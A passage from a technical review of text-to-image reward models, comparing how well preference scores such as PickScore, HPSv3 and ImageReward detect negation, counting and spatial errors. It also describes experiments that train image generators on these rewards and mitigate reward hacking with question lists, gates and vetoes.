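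Stricter quality control could remove useful votes. Of the pairs that annotators judged, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on those with an annotator confidence above 95%. If this means that nearly all raters agreed, a pair that split 75 to 25 because half the raters missed a spoon would be excluded. The filter removes careless votes, but it probably also removes many pairs in which the difference was real but easy to miss.

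### Reward scores on prompts with negation

Elfatairy and colleagues compared several scores with people's judgements of the 600 labelled images in NegT2IBench, their test of negated prompts. The table lists each score's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the share of requirements that people said each image met. The last row is a question-list judge for comparison.

| Score | All images | One positive statement | One negated statement | Colour prompts | Direction prompts |
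|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.28 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| HPSv2 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ImageReward | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| NegationCLIP | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, positive questions | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

A sixth score, BLIPScore, got 0.12 overall and −0.22 with one negated statement. PickScore was the best of the six overall, at 0.277 before rounding, but with one negated statement its scores had essentially no relation to whether the image was right. Each figure for one statement comes from only 90 images, so HPSv2's smaller drop could be due to chance, but PickScore's drop is too large for that.

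CLIPScore was never trained on votes, and its correlation fell in the same way, so the votes may not be the main cause. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which largely ignores "not", so they may have been unable to learn about negation however people voted. NegationCLIP was trained on captions with negation and did hardly any better. The reward models recovered somewhat on prompts with two positive and two negated statements, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.36. One likely reason is that these prompts name more objects, and the scores do reflect whether objects are present.

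Elfatairy and colleagues didn't test HPSv3 or any other reward model built on a recent vision-language model, so their results don't show whether newer reward models handle negation better.

### Accuracy by type of error

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison that includes newer models. Each model scored a right and a wrong description of the same image, and was correct if it scored the right one higher. Because the image didn't change, its beauty couldn't affect the result. Guessing would get 50%.

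The first column of results shows how well each model predicted human votes from ImageReward's test set. The other columns show its accuracy when the wrong description added something, replaced something, swapped details between objects, gave the wrong position or gave the wrong number.

| Model | Votes | Added | Replaced | Swapped | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 96.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
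| PickScore | 61.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 91.9 | 81.9 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 79.9 | 78.2 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 74.9 | 59.5 |
| VQAScore | 56.8 | 92.3 | 88.8 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6 | 98.3 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

UnifiedReward, from 2025, learned from both ratings and votes, and it writes its rating as text. VQAScore has not learned from votes at all.

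The three models from 2023 were good at detecting when a description mentioned something missing from the image, but they performed at chance on position and close to chance on number. HPSv3 was much better at position but worse than ImageReward at detecting additions, replacements and swaps, even though it was trained on more than eight times as many votes. On another counting test, with up to ten objects, HPSv3 reached 87.2% and ImageReward 63.4%, so the difficulty of counting depends a lot on the images.

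Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the most accurate model on every type of error in the table, but it predicted only 56.6% of the votes. Most votes therefore seem to depend on something other than the errors these tests cover. The reward models predicted 60 to 67% of the votes, which is close to the rate at which Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another, only about 65% of pairs.

### Does learning from votes make a model worse at checking?

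Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 from Qwen2-VL. Su and colleagues treat the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its starting point, and conclude that preference training lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Part of that gap may reflect a difference between the two versions of Qwen.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Su and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's votes and tested it before and after. Its average accuracy on the tests with fixed images fell from 85.4% to 78.4%, and its accuracy on position from 91.2% to 73.2%. It hardly helped to limit how much training could change the model or to average its weights with the original ones. Training the model's own probability of "yes" preserved more of its ability but made it about two points worse at predicting votes.

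Adding about 37,000 comparisons of a right and a wrong description of the same image, which made up 24% of the training data, did help. Average accuracy returned to 85.3%, while accuracy on votes stayed at 66.3%. Two reward models can predict votes equally well and differ greatly in what they check, as in the example with the spoon. But on a second test of spatial relations, the model scored lower with the extra comparisons (74.5%) than without them (78.9%), and both scores were below the original Qwen3-2B's 87.3%.

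Tests that change the prompt but keep the image fixed may underestimate reward models. Training with the Bradley-Terry formula compares only images for the same prompt, so a model can score every image lower for "four cups" than for "three cups" without penalty. Such a model might still rank images correctly for each prompt, but it would often be wrong on these tests.

Su and colleagues trained their model on comparisons like those in the test, so its high accuracy there is unsurprising. Choosing between images for the same prompt is a fairer way to compare reward models. When each reward model picked the best of 50 images for every prompt in GenEval, their model's choices were correct 64.5% of the time with one image generator and 78.1% with another. The next-best reward models were only 2.1 and 2.4 points behind.

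Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, also compared images for the same prompt, but looked at visible defects such as distorted objects. In each of 202 pairs, only one image had such a defect. HPS scored the image without the defect higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing. ImageReward reached 68%, and UnifiedReward 65% with ties counted as half. So a high reward doesn't guarantee that an image is well made either, even though raters could vote on that basis. Some of these defects also affect how well the image matches the prompt. For example, a duplicated object changes the count.

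### Which failures escape

In this table, "measured" means researchers have tested whether reward models penalize the failure. "Inferred" means examples or related tests suggest whether they do. Even a measured failure may come from the underlying model rather than the votes.

| Failure | Does it escape? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content shown | Measured for colours, materials and relations in the 2023 models; inferred for whole objects; unknown for HPSv3 | Correlations with people of −0.11 to 0.21 for one negated statement |
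| Item omitted from a long prompt | Inferred | Reward models detect 80–96% of additions to short captions, but Ban and colleagues report that votes miss omitted objects |
| Wrong exact count | Measured | 53–63% correct on one set of photographs, 63–87% on an easier set |
| Reversed relation | Measured | About 50% correct for the 2023 models, 86% for HPSv3 |
| Misread quantifier | Unknown | Neither Elfatairy and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested "all", "most" or "every" |
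| Unrequested addition | Inferred | Ban and colleagues found that some reward models encourage garbled text nobody asked for |
| Wrong style | Inferred | A generator trained on HPSv3 drew a photorealistic portrait when the prompt asked for a flat vector illustration |

Prompt length probably affects whether raters notice a missing item more than whether they notice any other failure. A missing cup is obvious if the prompt asks for a cup and a table. If the prompt lists twenty things, a rater would have to check both images against the list to find the missing one, and few people who are choosing the nicer picture will do that.

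Quantifiers are likely to be at least as difficult as counts, because raters would have to notice, for example, that one balloon in a picture of "all red balloons" is orange. But a single orange balloon also stands out, so raters might miss it less often than a wrong count, though this would need to be tested.

### The case for votes

A prompt often describes only part of what its author wants. Kirstain and colleagues argue that users are better judges than outsiders because they know what they had in mind. When the researchers' friends and colleagues tried to predict users' choices, they scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for guessing. PickScore reached 70.5%. It also had only the prompt and the images, with no information about what a particular user had in mind, so its small advantage probably came from learning tastes that many users share. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore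 sometimes scored a more attractive image above a more faithful one.

Votes can also be more reasonable than a literal check when a prompt leaves room for invention. For example, Ban and colleagues describe a prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style, where adding a woman or some flowers is a legitimate choice. They had a language model label prompts as strict, neutral or open, and penalised additions only for strict ones. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model about which were strict 89.5% of the time. Room for invention is a good reason not to penalise every addition, but a much weaker reason to accept a spoon when the prompt says "no spoon".

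Better vision-language models should also detect more of the mistakes that older reward models missed, as HPSv3's results on position suggest. But a reward model can detect a mistake without penalising it. If a description asks for three cups and most users would vote for a better picture with four over a worse one with three, a reward model that counts the cups correctly and predicts the votes perfectly will still give the picture with four the higher score.

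## Experiments that train image generators on these rewards

If a reward model scores a picture with four cups slightly above a less attractive one with three, it does little harm when it only ranks finished images. It can do much more when a developer trains a generator on it. In the method that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted to image generation, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and a reward model or judge scores them. Training then makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the other steps less likely. The strength of each push depends on the image's advantage:

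advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of 24 images earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, that image has an advantage of 4.8 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.2. If all 24 earn the same reward, the generator learns nothing from them.

A static test measures how often a reward is wrong about the images a generator normally makes. If one image in 500 has a flaw that raises its score, the test result will barely change. But whenever the generator makes such an image during training, the higher score makes similar images more likely, so the flaw can spread until most images have it. To limit this, many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the generator moves away from its original behaviour.

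### What different rewards do to the images

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on four rewards: the preference reward model HPS, an object detector, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPS combined with the detector.

Training on each reward mostly raised that reward's own score and the scores of similar measures. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate beauty score but lowered both measures of how well images match the prompt, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the fine-tuned judge had roughly the opposite effect on these measures. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

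Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, while training on the detector and on the fine-tuned judge produced plain scenes centred on the objects. All four rewards led to distortions, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate images for prompts that require general knowledge, such as one for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. These are the average ratings for the larger version of Janus-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1:

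| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and a penalty for distortions | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS made the images more beautiful but less realistic and slightly less faithful to their prompts. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, however, all four rewards improved all three ratings, so an imperfect reward can still help a weak generator. The penalty in the last row, which comes from a vision-language model that checks for visible defects, greatly improved realism but only restored faithfulness to the prompt to about its original level.

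### Prompts with different attainable rewards

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute some reward hacking to differences between prompts. When they made 50 images for each of 20 prompts, the highest reward varied from prompt to prompt. Suppose a picture of a sports car can score up to 0.9 without exploiting the reward model's errors, but a picture of a foggy field can score only 0.6. Training that pushes both towards 0.9 can then raise the field's score above 0.6 only by exploiting those errors, for example by adding colours that don't belong in fog.

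In the formula that Ba and colleagues criticise, training subtracts the reward from a constant target. A constant doesn't change the direction of training, so the target can't be the whole problem. The problem is more likely that training keeps pushing for a higher reward after a prompt has reached its best honest score. Group-based training can have the same problem even though it compares only images for the same prompt, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whatever small differences in reward remain.

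Their remedy is to set a separate target for each prompt. Before training, they generate 50 images per prompt and keep those that no other image beats across the rewards. They then train the generator towards the scores of these images. They also drop any reward model that starts to make the generator produce damaged images.

Ten annotators preferred the results to the original generator's images in 76% of comparisons. But the annotators judged prompt match and visual appeal together, so this figure doesn't show whether the images matched the prompts better. Only 17% of images improved on all four rewards in the study, compared with 14% for the best alternative, and only 44% of images had higher CLIP scores than the originals.

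### Five million votes

The largest experiment of this kind uses votes from Arena, a public site where people compare images from different generators without knowing which one made each image. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on about five million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, and used it to train the generator FLUX.2-dev.

With this reward alone, the score kept rising while the quality of the images levelled off and then fell. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained generator's images with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. At its best, the trained generator won 50.7% of the comparisons, compared with 46.1% when PickScore was the reward.

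Faithfulness to the prompt declined under both rewards. When Ban and colleagues compared images only on how well they followed the prompt, both trained generators won less than half the time, and their results got worse as training continued. Beauty did not decline with the Arena reward. The researchers attribute the loss of faithfulness to the use of a single score, which lets gains in beauty make up for missing content. This fits the earlier point that few votes depend on any particular requirement.

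They then added checks on the content of the images, but two ways of exploiting the reward remained. Among 205 failures of the best generator at that stage, they found unrequested, garbled text, such as meaningless letters on a napkin, and photorealism where the prompt asked for a cartoon or an illustration. For example, one prompt specified the storybook style of Elsa Beskow, but the generator produced something closer to a photograph.

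### Two lists, a gate and a veto

The full method combines several rewards:

1. Gemini 3 Pro turns each of 10,000 training prompts into yes/no questions about what the image should contain, about 18 per prompt. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers them, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. If an object is missing, questions that depend on it count as "no".
2. A second list covers exclusions, such as "no background", and unrequested additions. It also checks that the image keeps any style the prompt names.
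3. A gate turns the second list on only for prompts that a language model has labelled strict (31% of the total), not for neutral or open ones.
4. The preference reward and the two list rewards are put on a common scale and added with equal weight.
5. Two detectors look for garbled text and for a drift towards photorealism. If either finds a problem that matters for the prompt, it cancels any positive preference reward. A negative preference reward stays as it is, and an image earns nothing for avoiding the problem.

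To detect a drift towards photorealism, Qwen compares the new image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt.

These made-up scores for "a cartoon cat on a plain background" show what the veto does:

| Image | Preference | Requested content | Exclusions | Total without veto | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cartoon | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Cartoon with garbled text | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
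| Photorealistic cat | 1.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.7 |

Without the veto, the cartoon with garbled text gets the highest total because it is so attractive. With the veto, the plain cartoon does.

Finally, Ban and colleagues average the weights of two trained generators, one trained with the veto and one without it.

### What each part adds

These are the percentages of comparisons that each version of FLUX.2-dev won against the original, according to Gemini:

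| Rewards | With the Arena reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| The same, plus exclusions for strict prompts | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| The same, plus the veto | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 62.6 |

Training on requested content alone gave only 36.6%. Each result comes from a single training run and has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Ban and colleagues also chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts, which makes all the figures slightly too favourable.

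The list of requested content makes the clearest difference. The exclusions added 5.3 points with the Arena reward model but almost nothing with PickScore. On a separate set of 791 prompts, they raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%. The veto didn't raise the overall win rate, but when the generator trained with it won, the reason was more often its text or its faithfulness.

The ablations change one part of the method at a time. With the Arena reward model, applying the exclusions to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5% and removed harmless background details. Rewarding images for passing the two detectors, instead of using a veto, lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 52.6%, and applying the veto without checking whether the problem mattered for the prompt lowered it to 55.9%. Averaging two checkpoints from the same training run gave a win rate of 64.4%, compared with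 66.0% for checkpoints from two different runs.

Training the reward model on more votes also raised the win rate. With both lists, it was 53.7% for 10,000 votes, 60.7% for 100,000 and 64.2% for the full set. The reward model trained on 10,000 votes did at least as well with the lists as the one trained on the full set did without them.

After training, FLUX.2-dev's score on Arena's public leaderboard rose from 1132.8 to 1202. On the usual Elo scale, that means the trained version would beat the original in about 60% of votes. Ideogram-4's score rose from 1204 to 1224, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes. Its new score has a margin of error of 13 points, so the gain could be much smaller. Ideogram-4 also needed an extra reward for accurate text, because training could badly damage the lettering in its images.

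### Whether the images became more faithful

We can't answer this question from the leaderboard, because its scores come from the same kind of votes that trained the reward model. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study led by the same researcher, tested 11 commercial generators on 310 long prompts, with about 30 questions per prompt. Votes and faithfulness were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of about 0.64 between leaderboard position and faithfulness. Recraft V4 was 29th on the public leaderboard but fourth of the 11 for faithfulness, while HunyuanImage 3.0 was 15th on the leaderboard and tenth for faithfulness.

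Ban and colleagues report overall win rates for the finished FLUX.2-dev, but no separate win rate for faithfulness. They report that without the veto, composition decided 65% of the wins and faithfulness decided 9%. With the veto, faithfulness decided 16%. These shares don't show how often the trained generator lost because it was less faithful.

*Arena-T2I Hard* provides more direct evidence about the first list. It trained two older generators and measured the share of requirements that their images met:

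| Training reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| HPSv3 | 28.1% | 46.8% |
| PickScore | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| PickScore and requested content | 40.5% | 52.9% |

Training on preference rewards alone had mixed effects on faithfulness, but adding the list reward improved it for both generators. The test is somewhat biased towards the list reward because the same model wrote the questions for training and testing, though a different model answered them. People preferred the Stable Diffusion model trained on both rewards to the original in 55.9% of 760 votes, but they were choosing the better image overall, so the votes don't measure faithfulness alone.

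No comparable test covers the exclusions, and their wording may cause errors. For every question on the second list, "yes" counts as compliance, including the question of whether the image is "free of prominent objects, scenery, or decorative details" that nobody requested. In Elfatairy and colleagues' tests, negated wording led one judge to accept most violations. If Qwen3.6-27B has the same weakness, images with forbidden content will often earn the full reward. This is an inference, since neither group tested that model on such questions.

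The closest evidence about the judge's accuracy is for its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, which in *Arena-T2I Hard* agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions about requested content. The older Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to about half of the questions whose right answer was "no".

The gate can also let violations through. In the researchers' check of 400 labels, the language model had mislabeled 22 of the 122 strict prompts as neutral or open, so the exclusions would have had no effect on those 22. A neutral prompt can also contain an explicit "no". The second list then includes a question about it, but the gate switches that question off. The first list may still cover the exclusion, as it did for one logo with "no background".

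### Training on a detector's verdicts

A detector-based reward depends only on what the detector finds, so an image's beauty can't raise it directly. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's judge as the reward, adding partial credit for near misses. If a prompt asks for three cups, an image with four earns 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The generator's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%. With a KL penalty, four automatic measures of image quality hardly changed on other prompts.

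Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, asked how much of this the generator could already do. They made 32 images for each of 553 prompts that were not used in training, and required exactly the right number of each object. The last column shows how many images the original generator needs, on average, for one of them to be right as often as a single image from the trained one:

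| Skill | Before | After | Original images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 5 |
| Two coloured objects | 37% | 79% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 94% | more than 128 |

For counting, a user could get a similar result without training by generating eight images and letting the judge choose, but this did not work for spatial relations. On 31 spatial prompts, the original generator never succeeded in 32 attempts, while the trained one succeeded 93% of the time. When both objects appeared in an image for these prompts, they were arranged correctly 5% of the time before training and 98% after.

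The same detector supplied the reward and the test, so some of the improvement may come from drawing objects in a way the detector recognises. For "a purple bear", the original generator drew a purple toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and rejected. A version trained without the KL penalty learned to draw the kind of bear the detector recognised, always in the same pale style. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) also notes that GenEval favours simple, unambiguous images. Still, this is unlikely to explain a rise from 16% to 94%.

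Other generators trained with detectors have improved at some skills but not others. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accuracy on position rose from 55% to 89%, but accuracy on counting stayed at 67.5%. This may be partly because the study's judge required an exact count and gave no credit for near misses.

Training on these rewards can make images less varied even when it makes them more accurate. *ReNFT* (2026) found that images made from the same prompt became much more alike after training on either GenEval or PickScore, and proposed a short second round of training to restore some of the variety. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes generators that cover images with gigantic text when rewarded for accurate lettering, and *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) found that training on text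 accuracy made images slightly less beautiful.

### Training on question lists

Question lists can cover styles, actions and other requirements that a detector can't check. *RubricRL* (2025) rewards a generator for the share of criteria its image meets. However, a generator can satisfy the questions and still produce a poor image. One prompt in Ban and colleagues' study asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained with rewards for preference and requested content added a solid wooden horse, presumably because it made the toys easier to recognise. When the question list was the only reward, the images lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery.

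That is a reason to combine a question list with other rewards. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses a question list together with separate rewards for beauty, lettering and natural appearance. It also penalises any visible text if the prompt is incompatible with text.

A combined reward still involves a compromise. *Arena-T2I Hard* replaced PickScore with a second question list about beauty. The resulting generator lost overall to the original combination, winning 48.3% of comparisons, but it won about 60% of those in which the researchers could infer from the judge's written reasoning which image the judge considered more faithful. That reasoning was too unclear to classify in roughly a third of cases.
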